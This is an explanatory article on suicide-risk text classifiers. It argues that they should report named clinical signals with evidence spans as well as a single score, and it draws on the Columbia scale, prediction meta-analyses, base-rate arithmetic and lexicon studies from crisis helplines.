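# Why clinical risk classifiers should report specific signals as well as a risk score: methods, audits, evidence and trade-offs

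## What is a clinical risk classifier, and what does it mean for it to report signals?

A clinical risk classifier is a computer program that reads text and estimates whether the writer, or a patient the text describes, may be in danger. Most of the examples here concern suicide risk. Crisis lines, hospitals and chatbot companies all hold more text than their staff can read closely, and a classifier picks out the text that needs a person's attention soon. Its usual output is a risk score, a single number normally between 0 and 1. A classifier can also mark clinical signals, which are named, clinically defined signs such as hopelessness or a stated plan, as present or absent. Ideally, each signal comes with an evidence span, the exact words in the text that support it.

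### From a message to an action

Suppose someone types to a chatbot: "I know this will never get better. Most nights I wish I just wouldn't wake up." Software turns the words into numbers, and the classifier uses them to compute a risk score, say 0.62. The system acts only if the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen in advance. This message would trigger a response if the threshold were 0.5, but if it were 0.7 nothing would happen, and probably nobody would learn that the message came close. An operator can also set two thresholds, perhaps 0.5 for showing a banner with helpline numbers and 0.8 for sending the message to a human reviewer.

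A classifier's threshold sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. OpenAI has also described content getting past its blocks because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and it responded by tuning the thresholds. Lowering a threshold can catch more of these cases, but it also flags more harmless text and doesn't fix whatever caused the underestimate.

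Chatbot conversations are the newest of the three main settings. Anthropic runs a small AI model over active conversations on Claude.ai, and when the model flags one, a banner points the user to helplines and trained crisis staff. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the detector looks for users in distress, users who want to help somebody else, and fiction with heavy themes of suicide or self-harm. A person in crisis, a worried sister and a novelist may therefore all see the same banner, which seems tolerable because an unneeded banner is only a slight inconvenience to the novelist.

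A mistake has more serious consequences in the process that OpenAI describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify that person. A small team of trained reviewers then checks the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. The contact receives a short notice, without any details of the chat, only if the reviewers share the concern. OpenAI does not specify in the announcement whether the reviewers start from a score, a list of signals or the conversation alone.

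Crisis lines are the second setting. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) describes a research model developed on chats from krisenchat, a German service for people up to age 25. The model reads a whole session, typically two hours of messages at most, and returns three probabilities: not suicidal, suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers methods, intent and attempts.

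The third setting is clinical notes, where the text is usually a clinician's account of the patient. Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior*, point out that most of the clinical detail in health records is in free text, where a keyword search easily misses it. In one small sample of records, suicidal ideation appeared in phrases such as "go to sleep and not wake up". A search for "suicidal" would miss both that phrase and the invented message.

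In every setting, the amount of text a classifier reads affects what it can detect. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, so a classifier that reads one message at a time may miss what a reader of the whole conversation would notice.

### The Columbia scale, an assessment made of items

Clinicians had itemised assessments well before anyone trained a classifier on crisis chats. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is the obvious model for a detector that returns signals, and Thomas's raters used it to label the German chats. Researchers at three American universities developed it and published their first validation results in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011). Earlier work had put passive thoughts, intent and behaviour on one continuum. The Columbia team separated thoughts from behaviour, and graded the thoughts in five steps:

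1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. active thoughts of ending one's life, without any thought of how;
3. thoughts that include a method, but no worked-out plan and no intent to act;
4. some intent to act, without a specific plan;
5. intent together with a plan that the person has worked out at least in part.

Separate items cover behaviour: actual attempts, interrupted attempts, attempts the person broke off, preparations, and self-injury without any wish to die. Other items cover how often the thoughts come, how long they last, how far the person can control them, and how much medical harm an attempt did.

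The *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* screener, a short version for primary care, has six yes-or-no questions. A patient who denies active suicidal thoughts skips the questions on method, intent and plan but still answers the one on behaviour, because someone who denies such thoughts today may have made an attempt last month. The last question answered "yes" determines the response. A wish to be dead leads to a referral to behavioural health, while intent, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months, leads to a consultation and safety precautions. A colleague can see from the completed sheet why the clinic took precautions with a patient. Salvi (2019), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, cautions that the scale is a first screen and should not replace a complete clinical evaluation.

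The 2011 validation also included an early comparison of types of suicidal ideation with a total score. Among 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, those with a history of ideation with intent had about three times the odds of another attempt during the study (odds ratio 3.26). The total score on an older instrument, the Scale for Suicide Ideation, did not predict another attempt (odds ratio 1.02). The researchers suggested that specific types of ideation might be more useful than a sum of many characteristics.

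This is weak evidence that reporting signals is better than reporting scores. Only 15 participants made an attempt, including aborted and interrupted attempts, and the 95% confidence interval around the threefold figure runs from 1.02 to 10.45. The older scale's two items on intent did not significantly predict attempts on their own either. The Columbia scale's advantage may therefore come from how it defines and words its items, and have little to do with reporting items separately.

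The PHQ-9 is a familiar depression questionnaire with nine items. Patients rate each item from 0 to 3 for the past two weeks, giving a total between 0 and 27. The ninth item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Two patients can both have a total of 9 when one rated that item 0 and the other rated it 3. A clinician who sees only the totals cannot tell which patient reported these thoughts.

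### Four meanings of "feature"

Papers on explainable classifiers often promise to show the "features" behind a decision. The word covers four quite different things, and the invented message looks different under each. (The counts below are real, the word weights and activations made up.)

| Kind of feature | What a classifier could return for the message |
|---|---|
| Words | "never" +0.14, "wish" +0.11, "wake" +0.19 |
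| Linguistic measures | 16 words, of which 3 are first-person singular pronouns (19%), 2 are negations and 1 is absolutist ("never") |
| Clinical concepts | Wish to be dead: present ("I wish I just wouldn't wake up"). Hopelessness: present ("this will never get better"). Active suicidal thoughts, method, intent, plan, past behaviour: not stated |
| Internal activations | 0.13, −0.87, 0.40 and several hundred more numbers, none of which has a name |

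All four appear in Thomas's study. The model takes in words and turns each message into 768 numbers. It learned from labels that raters based on the Columbia scale, and Thomas explains its decisions mostly by listing linguistic traits, such as self-reference, negation and absolutist language.

Of the four, only the clinical concepts are clinical signals. A clinician can check "wish to be dead" against a written definition and the patient's words, and then knows what to ask next. A pronoun rate of 19% may be accurate, and earlier research links first-person pronouns to suicidal ideation, but a clinician can't use the rate to plan a patient's care.

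The entry "not stated" in the table is different from a "no". A clinician who works through the Columbia questions hears a yes or a no to each one she asks, but a classifier has only what the person wrote. "No plan" in its output could mean that the writer denied having a plan or never mentioned one, and a reviewer would treat those two cases very differently.

Signals can also be lost before training, when researchers simplify the labels. Thomas merged the upper Columbia levels into one class, so a young person who has thought of a method but has no intent to act is in the same class as one who has made an attempt. *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) used a competition dataset of Reddit posts whose labels had been simplified in a similar way. The team that first built the dataset had marked individual sentences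 with 17 kinds of trigger, such as helplessness. The competition version left out the triggers and kept only each post's risk label, which was one of four.

### Reasons that enter the decision and reasons that come afterwards

Two detectors can show a reviewer the same output, "0.62: hopelessness, wish to be dead". The first marks the signals and then calculates the score from those marks alone, which makes it interpretable by design. If the reviewer corrects "hopelessness" to absent, the score changes. The second is an opaque network that calculates the score from its activations, after which a separate program writes the list of reasons. The reviewer can cross out every item on that list without changing the score.

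Researchers call an explanation faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output, and plausible if those reasons look right to a human reader. Suppose the opaque network had reacted to "most nights" because many of the high-risk chats in its training data mentioned the night. The explanation "hopelessness, wish to be dead" would still satisfy clinicians, but it would be unfaithful. The explanation "the phrase 'most nights'" would look absurd to them, but it would be faithful and so more useful to anyone trying to find out what is wrong with the detector.

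Thomas added explanations after training with SHAP, a feature attribution method that estimates how much each fragment of text contributed to an output by comparing many combinations of fragments. Because SHAP works from the model's own outputs, its results are more closely tied to the model than a freely written rationale would be. Thomas treats the match between the highlighted language and earlier research on suicidal language as validation, but this match shows only that the explanations are plausible. Showing that they are faithful would require tests that change the text or the model and measure the effect on the output. Thomas acknowledges that the weight of a word in such a network depends on its context, which limits how far the findings generalise.

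This distinction is harder to make with large language models. In one set-up, Pokrywka and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write an explanation of each post before giving the risk label. A language model generates each word from the words before it, so the explanation could have influenced the label, but the order alone doesn't prove that it did.

### How to measure whether a detector is right

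Suppose a detector screens 1,000 chats, and trained raters have judged that 100 of them show suicidal ideation. The detector flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity (or recall) is 80%. It doesn't flag 810 of the other 900, so its specificity is 90%. It has flagged 170 chats, 80 of them correctly, so its positive predictive value (or precision) is 47%. Precision drops as the condition gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Thomas rebalanced the test data so that the rarer classes appeared more often, so the precision of 0.69 for advanced suicidal engagement would probably be lower on a live service where such chats are less common.

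Unlike those three measures, the AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen at-risk chat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen chat from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Thomas's model reached 0.87 for advanced suicidal engagement.

A risk score is well calibrated if it matches how often chats with that score turn out to be at risk. Of 100 chats scored 0.3, for example, about 30 should be at risk. A detector can rank chats well and still be poorly calibrated. Thomas's model gave probabilities for both suicidal classes that were too low above 0.5 and too high below it, and Thomas concludes that the model needs recalibration before clinical use. If an operator set a threshold on those scores, the actual risk at that threshold would differ from the score.

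All of these figures treat the raters' judgement as the truth, so it matters how often raters agree with one another. If two clinicians each mark half of 100 texts as showing hopelessness, chance alone would produce 50 agreements. The kappa statistic corrects for this. If they agree on 80 texts, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* reports a kappa of 0.88 between the scale's classification of suicide attempts and that of an independent expert panel. But attempts are events, which are easier to agree on than states of mind. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether chatbot replies to people in distress were desirable, the clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time, with no correction for chance.

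A detector that returns signals needs these figures for each signal. It might catch nearly every stated wish to be dead but miss half the statements of intent, and an overall AUC would not show this.

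## What does a single risk score leave out?

Suppose two people write to the same chatbot. Ruth writes, "I've felt low for months and nothing is going to change. I barely sleep, I have nobody to talk to, and some mornings I'm sorry I woke up." Tom writes, "I keep thinking about killing myself. I've written letters to the kids and found someone to take the dog." A classifier gives each a risk score of 0.40.

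Ruth's message contains five clinical signals: hopelessness, passive ideation (a wish to be dead), depressed mood, loneliness and poor sleep. Tom's contains two, active ideation and preparation. A detector that adds up weighted signals could score both messages 0.40 if each of Tom's signals carried more weight than each of Ruth's.

The two need different help. Somebody should ask Ruth directly whether she has thought of killing herself, because her message doesn't make this clear. If she hasn't, she needs an appointment soon, treatment for depression, help with her sleep and regular contact with someone. Tom needs to talk to a trained person today. That person should ask what he intends and when, agree a safety plan with him, and limit his access to anything he might use to harm himself. The Columbia screener would also distinguish between them, with a referral for Ruth and a consultation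 and safety precautions for Tom.

A banner with a helpline number may be a reasonable first step for Ruth, but it is too little for Tom. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human who is trained in suicide risk assessment and can get them into care.

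No threshold can separate Ruth from Tom. With a threshold of 0.5, neither gets a response, and with 0.3, both get the same one. An operator could send everyone above 0.3 to a human reviewer, who would see the difference as soon as she read the two messages. She would learn it from the text, though, because the score would only have sent both messages to her.

A better classifier should probably score Tom higher, but it would still give other people equal scores, because it turns many different messages into one number. Sometimes equal scores are correct. If the score estimates the chance of an attempt within a year, Ruth and Tom could have the same chance, with hers spread over the year and most of his in the next few days. A perfectly calibrated classifier would then give them the same score, even though they would need different help.

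Ratings in therapy can also hide how suicidal thoughts vary between sessions. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania sent 62 veterans and serving military personnel at risk of suicide four questions about suicidal urges every other day for about a month. According to PhillyVoice's *Mental health check-ins to smartphones may monitor suicide risk* (2026), the researchers warn that a patient with steady, moderate suicidal thoughts and another with one intense spike in an otherwise calm week may give similar ratings at their next session.

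### Rare events and false alarms

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Take 100,000 users, of whom 150 would have such conversations, and assume a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. (Both figures are assumptions and describe no real product.)

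| | Indicators present | Indicators absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | about 4,990 | about 5,110 |
| No alarm | 30 | about 94,860 | about 94,890 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only about 2.3% of the alarms are correct, or one in 43, because 5% of the 99,850 people without indicators is far more than 80% of the 150 people with them. Even a detector that missed nobody would be correct in only 2.9% of its alarms. Raising specificity to 99% helps more, increasing the figure to about 11%, though it usually means missing more cases.

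OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when the thing measured is so rare. Even if the true share were 0.3%, twice as high, only about 4.6% of alarms would be right. NPR applies the 0.15% to ChatGPT's reported 900 million weekly users and gets more than 1.35 million people a week. At the assumed error rates, a detector covering all those users would also produce about 45 million false alarms a week.

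If the detector attaches a list of signals to each of the same 5,110 alarms, 120 of them are still right, but a reviewer can better choose which to read first. Reading them all at one minute each would take her 85 hours. With signals and evidence spans, she can start with the alarms that mention preparation, leave those that mention only passive ideation for later in the day, and probably close a novelist's chapter after one look at the highlighted sentence. If she sorted by score instead, Ruth and Tom would still be next to each other.

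A queue sorted by signals is a second classifier with its own errors. If the detector misses the letters in Tom's message, his message drops towards the bottom of the queue. The operator has to measure how often that happens.

### How well do scores predict suicide?

The alarms in that sum concern words a person has already written, and a reviewer can check them by reading. Many risk scores have the harder task of forecasting an act that may happen months later. In 2017 Franklin and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, on 50 years of research into risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviours. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) reports that traditional statistical models predicted only slightly better than chance and did not improve over those five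 decades.

The largest recent test gives little support to Hummel and colleagues' view that machine learning can do better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed groups of patients and predicted suicide, the models had an AUC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. They therefore classified more than half of the people who later died by suicide as low-risk. At a suicide rate of 0.7%, about 6% of the patients classified as high-risk died by suicide.

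Some of the more impressive results in this field owe a lot to study design. Case-control studies compare people who harmed themselves with people who didn't, often in equal numbers, and false alarms look rare when half the sample are cases. For self-harm treated in hospital, pooled sensitivity was 82% in case-control studies and 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so the pooled figures may still be too favourable.

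To show how far the base rate limits any such model, they used the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It measures how much more often a model flags people who go on to harm themselves than people who don't. The pooled ratios lay between 6.5 and 9.9. A model with a ratio of 10 would be right in the following share of its alarms:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Alarms that are right |
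|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Although the assumed chatbot detector's ratio of 16 is better than any of the pooled figures, 98% of its alarms are false. The last row looks more useful, but clinicians mostly want to know about the next few days or weeks. Fewer people harm themselves in that time, so a smaller share of alarms is correct.

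Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are no better than the older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, had already advised clinicians against using risk questionnaires to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. NICE recommends that after an episode of self-harm, a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment to work out with the patient why they did it and what they need.

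This criticism also applies to lists of signals. If a hospital gave full care to patients with "preparation" on their list and sent everyone else home, it would still be sorting people into high and low risk. Even the Columbia screener, which matches levels of care to answers, conflicts slightly with the English advice. Practice differs in the United States, where the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends screening every patient over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal ideation. Patients can at least confirm or deny such thoughts on the day they are screened.

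NICE's alternative is also hard to apply to a chatbot. A hospital can offer an assessment to every patient it treats for self-harm, but a company can't offer one to hundreds of millions of users, so it has to sort them somehow.

### One overall rating against 87 items

A large American study shows how much information can disappear when a clinician sums up an assessment in one word. Kate Bentley and colleagues studied 89,957 patients of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, record risk and protective factors, and then label the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers tested how well that one label predicted a suicide attempt recorded in an emergency department within 90 days. They then trained machine learning models on all 87 items that the clinicians had recorded in the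 same assessments. Nonacs (2025), in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk*, gives the results:

| Setting | Attempts within 90 days | AUC, clinician's overall rating | AUC, model using all 87 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the emergency department, where attempts were most common, the clinicians' risk label predicted them only slightly better than chance. The information those clinicians had recorded was enough to make considerably better predictions.

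The model's output is itself a single score, so the study does not show that signals are better than scores. It shows that people are poor at combining 87 items in their heads and that a statistical model is better at it. It also shows that the items are worth keeping, since nobody could have trained the model if the hospitals had stored only the label. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. A scale with four levels produces many ties, which tend to lower the AUC. Clinicians also normally act when they rate a patient "high", which may prevent an attempt and make a correct rating look wrong.

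The model's better ranking did not solve the base-rate problem either. In their review, Spittal and colleagues report that the model had a positive predictive value of 2.2% for attempts over 180 days.

### When a ranking is what you need

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) supports the Mass General Brigham result. The researchers recruited 1,818 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with psychiatric problems, and asked the treating clinicians how likely each patient was to attempt suicide within one month and within six. The clinicians' predictions had AUCs of 0.67 at one month and 0.60 at six, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for a model that combined the patients' own answers on a tablet with their health records. The clinicians could have looked at the same records, but they would have had little time to absorb them in a busy emergency department.

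A ranking of this quality has practical uses. The 29% of patients whom the one-month model placed at highest risk accounted for 65% of the attempts in that month, and close to a third of these patients made an attempt. The half at lowest risk accounted for only 6%. Nock and colleagues sensibly distinguish between cheap and expensive kinds of help. Safety planning and follow-up calls are so cheap that they would be cost-effective even for the lowest-risk patients in this group, so no model is needed to ration them. Psychiatric hospitalisation and intensive case management are expensive, and clinicians could use a ranking to give the scarce places to the patients at highest risk.

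Spittal and colleagues dispute this use of prediction as well. They accept that a simulation study found follow-up contact cost-effective when the test used to allocate it identified as few as 17% of cases, at a specificity of 95%. But such a test misses the other 83%, many of whom could have benefited. The disagreement depends largely on whether a service can treat everyone. If it can, ranking patients mainly gives it an excuse to leave some out. Otherwise it will have to rank them somehow, and these studies suggest that a statistical model would do so better than a clinician's overall impression.

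The patients in the Boston study were at unusually high risk (about 13% attempted suicide within a month), so its figures are weak evidence about chatbot users. Only 61% of the patients completed the one-month survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but acknowledge that it may still have biased the results.

In September 2026 Matthew Nock's group at Harvard reported that it had forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened, and 87% of a wider set of events that included hospital stays to prevent an attempt (FAS Current, *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance*, 2026). The group followed more than 600 adults and adolescents who had recently left emergency psychiatric care or an inpatient clinic. An app offered them six short surveys a day for three months, then one a day for another three. The questions covered the urge and intent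 to die, the ability to resist, and 17 moods and emotions. The researchers also used behaviour, such as how long people took to open a survey.

That is much closer to the timescale on which a clinician can act than the six months or a year of most earlier models. However, 75% is a sensitivity, and FAS Current reports no false-alarm rate. A rule that flagged every participant every week would have a sensitivity of 100%. The result also depends on people answering questions several times a day, which produces very different data from what they happen to type to a chatbot.

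Even in this study, a named signal gives a clinician information that the forecast alone would not. Agitation was a far stronger indicator than depression, and each extra point on its 0–10 scale was associated with an 11% higher likelihood of an attempt. A therapist who learns that her patient's risk has risen this week can phone him, and if she also learns that he has become very agitated, she has some idea of what to talk about.

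### Reasons a clinician can act on

Hummel and colleagues studied a project at GGzE, a mental health institution in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where clinicians asked for this kind of information about a suicide prediction model. GGzE's data scientists used the records of 5,044 patients to predict suicide attempts and deaths within a month among people in hospital with severe mental illness. They chose a complex model because accuracy was the first goal, and the model met the target. The clinicians saw its potential but insisted on knowing why a patient's risk was high, so that they could trust the model, account for their decisions and plan treatment. The team then made explanation a core requirement.

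Hummel and colleagues call an output actionable if a clinician can use it to find something that would change the predicted outcome. To do that, she needs to know which factors contributed most, which of them can be changed, and which treatment is likely to help. A score alone doesn't show her whether it rests mainly on age, sex and an attempt ten years ago, which give her little to work on, or on poor sleep, drinking and a recent separation, which suggest several things to do this week.

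The evidence from Eindhoven is limited. It comes from one project, the researchers learned the clinicians' views mostly through the development team, and nobody had yet used the model on patients. It shows what clinicians wanted, but not that giving them reasons improves care.

After finding that prediction performed poorly, Spittal and colleagues propose that future research test whether machine learning can identify modifiable risk factors in individual patients. They expect this to be easier, since many risk factors are far more common than suicide. The arithmetic supports this. If 200 of 1,000 clinic patients express hopelessness, a detector with the same assumed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% would flag 160 of them correctly and 40 other patients wrongly, so 80% of its flags would be right. A clinician can also check each flag by asking the patient, which she cannot do with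 a forecast of events months away.

But a factor that predicts an attempt need not cause it. Poor sleep may raise Ruth's risk, or it may only accompany the depression that does, in which case sleeping tablets would change her list of signals without making her much safer. A detector trained to predict attempts cannot distinguish these cases, so clinicians have to choose treatment based on trials and their knowledge of the patient. Spittal and colleagues also leave open whether software would find modifiable factors better than a conversation with the patient and the family.

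The names of the factors can also mislead. GGzE's records had no direct measure of a patient's social life, so the team built a factor called "social network" from the number and type of contacts on file. It estimated the "quality of the therapeutic relationship" from the number of main practitioners a patient had during the hospital stay. The team knew these were crude proxies but had nothing better. A clinician who reads "weak social network" on a dashboard may start arranging company for a patient who has friends missing from the file.

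## How can a detector compute its decision from named signals?

The simplest way is to give each signal a fixed weight and add up the weights of the signals that are present. Logistic regression, the most familiar additive model, uses this formula:

log-odds = intercept + (weight 1 × signal 1) + (weight 2 × signal 2) + …

A signal is 1 if the message contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The intercept is the starting value for a message with no signals. The odds are the probability of risk divided by the probability of no risk, so a risk score of 0.40 means odds of 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −0.4. The model adds weights in log-odds because their sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The software then converts the sum to a risk score by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

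### Ruth's and Tom's scores

The weights below are invented. A real model would learn them from messages that people had already labelled.

| | Weight | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Hopelessness | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Passive ideation | 1.2 | 1.2 | |
| Depressed mood | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Loneliness | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Poor sleep | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Active ideation | 2.0 | | 2.0 |
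| Preparation | 1.6 | | 1.6 |
| **Log-odds** | | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Risk score** | | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A message with none of these signals would score 0.02. Each signal multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, about 2.5 (e^0.9) for hopelessness and about 7.4 (e^2.0) for active ideation.

Suppose Tom had instead written, "I keep thinking about killing myself. A friend of mine wrote letters to his kids and found someone to take the dog." The detector still marks preparation, but a reviewer looks at the highlighted words, sees that they are about the friend, and sets preparation to 0. Tom's log-odds fall to −2.0 and his score to 0.12. She can check that sum by hand because this detector is interpretable by design.

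I still wouldn't call the corrected score safe. At a threshold of 0.3, Tom would now get no response, although he has told the chatbot that he keeps thinking about killing himself. (His friend may need help too.) An operator can prevent this with a rule that sends active ideation to a human, whatever the total score. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in Anian, a support system for people who are pregnant or have recently given birth. Anian gets one risk level from the user's words and another from their voice, and acts on the higher of the two, so a calm voice can't cancel out an alarming sentence, as it might if the system added the two levels.

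Reviewers may also want to know how much each signal contributed to Tom's original score of 0.40, but the probability can't be divided exactly among the signals. Removing preparation alone lowers the score by 0.28 and removing active ideation alone lowers it by 0.32, which adds up to 0.60, more than the score itself. The contributions add up only in log-odds, so a dashboard should show them in log-odds or rank them.

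### The Suicide Risk Lexicon

A detector first has to find the signals in the text. The simplest method uses a lexicon, which lists words and phrases for each signal. The software counts how often those words and phrases occur, and the model multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results.

In September 2026 Daniel Low, Satrajit Ghosh and colleagues published a study of a lexicon built for this purpose. They started from 49 risk factors that earlier research had linked to suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, drafted words and phrases for each factor. The researchers reviewed the drafts by hand, and clinical experts checked the result. The final Suicide Risk Lexicon has about 60 entries per factor, or roughly 3,000 in all.

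The researchers tried the model on about 16,000 anonymised conversations from Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit whose trained volunteers support people by text message. They used the crisis line's own assessments to sort the conversations into three levels: non-suicidal, suicidal ideation without imminent risk, and imminent risk (Michalowski, 2026, *Estimating suicide risk from text*). People at imminent risk had a plan for suicide or intended to die within 48 hours. The model learned a weight for each factor, and the researchers then tested it on conversations not used in training.

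The team's preprint, *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models*, reports that the lexicon did better than LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a widely used general lexicon, and about as well as some deep learning models. LIWC is not very hard to beat in this field because it covers few of the ways people talk about mental illness. Matching some deep learning models is more impressive for a method that counts phrases. The method can also run on a personal computer, so a clinic could use it without sending patients' messages to an outside company.

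Active suicidal ideation and direct self-injury pointed to imminent risk more strongly than passive ideation or depressed mood did. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Cientistas criam IA que identifica sinais de risco de suicídio em mensagens* (2026), references to lethal means and to substance use also had high weights, while anxiety, post-traumatic stress and emotional pain had moderate weights and fatigue had little. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «βλέπει» τον κίνδυνο αυτοκτονίας μέσα στις λέξεις*, a report on the Greek news site Dnews, adds that expressions of hopelessness counted for less than direct references to suicidal behaviour, and that the tool can highlight the phrases behind each estimate.

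This ranking suggests that a detector should give Tom a higher score than Ruth. Low mood and tiredness are so common among people with suicidal thoughts that they are little help in identifying which of them are in immediate danger.

However, the outcome in this study was the crisis line's assessment, and nobody tracked which texters later attempted suicide. The definition of imminent risk already included a plan or an intention to die, so it isn't surprising that talk of lethal means and active ideation ranked near the top. A stricter test uses only the start of each conversation, as *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) does in its study of the 49 factors. If a texter's first messages can predict the volunteer's later conclusion, a crisis line could use them to decide whom to answer first.

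### Theory-based signals on an Israeli helpline

Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) had already tried a similar approach in Hebrew, in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*. They used more than 17,500 chats from 2017 to 2021 on Sahar, an Israeli online crisis helpline. Sahar's volunteers had marked about 3,100 of them as suicidal, meaning the caller expressed thoughts of killing themselves. Three clinical psychologists relabelled 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels, and agreement was fairly good (kappa 0.73).

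The team took its risk factors from the main theories of suicide and its wording from established questionnaires, then added phrases from 200 chats that volunteers had marked as suicidal. The resulting lexicon has 20 categories. Each entry indicates either higher or lower risk, so "I feel people care for me" counts as evidence against a lack of belonging.

The researchers gave the lexicon counts to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They also used the lexicon to help train SR-BERT, a neural network that reads the whole conversation, by having it predict the lexicon counts for a chat.

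| Model | Decides from | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Lexicon counts | 55% | 67% | 0.77 |
| SR-BERT without the lexicon exercise | Whole conversation | 73% | 68% | 0.92 |
| SR-BERT with the lexicon exercise | Whole conversation | 78% | 69% | 0.92 |

Of every 100 suicidal chats, the phrase-count method missed 45 and the better version of SR-BERT missed 22. Adding up weights can't be the main reason for that gap, because XGBoost can combine signals in more complicated ways and did better than logistic regression on the same counts. Most of the gap must have come from an earlier step, when the software reduced each conversation to a handful of counts.

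The lexicon exercise helped SR-BERT find more suicidal chats. When the team removed every chat that contained an explicit suicidal phrase in later tests, both versions of SR-BERT did much worse, but the one with the lexicon exercise did less badly. Imminent risk was even harder to detect. Volunteers had recorded it in only about 1% of the labelled chats, and the team's best model found 39% of those.

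Grimland and colleagues present their work as opening the "black box" of machine learning, but I think they claim too much. SR-BERT computes its decision from its internal activations. To find out which factors mattered, the researchers ran a separate logistic regression on the lexicon counts and the volunteers' labels. That regression describes how suicidal chats differ from other chats, but it did not use SR-BERT, so it does not show how SR-BERT reaches its decisions.

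The regression still shows which factors were associated with suicidal thoughts among the callers. Hopelessness had the highest odds ratio (2.08), followed by past suicide attempts (1.72), self-harm (1.45) and the feeling of not belonging (1.35). Depressive symptoms had little association (1.06). The figure for past attempts is hard to interpret because the phrases in that category include "kill myself", which callers also use about current thoughts. The category therefore partly measures the outcome it is meant to predict.

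The natural logarithm of an odds ratio can serve as a weight in an additive model. Hopelessness, with an odds ratio of 2.08, would get a weight of 0.73. But the researchers tested the factors one at a time, and people who feel hopeless often also feel that they don't belong, so a detector that added both weights would count some of the same distress twice. To avoid this, a developer has to fit all the weights together.

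Signal weights also depend on whom the detector is meant to identify. Hopelessness ranked first on Sahar but well below active ideation at Crisis Text Line. Both results can be right, because the Israeli researchers were separating callers with suicidal thoughts from callers without them, whereas Low and Ghosh's team mainly wanted to identify those in imminent danger. A service that used Sahar's weights to decide who needs help tonight would probably put too many people like Ruth ahead of people like Tom.

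Some of the weights would be dangerous to use. Callers who mentioned bullying were less likely to be suicidal (odds ratio 0.81), probably because many had contacted Sahar about the bullying itself. If a developer added this to the invented model as a weight of −0.22, Ruth's score would fall from 0.40 to 0.35 when she mentioned being bullied.

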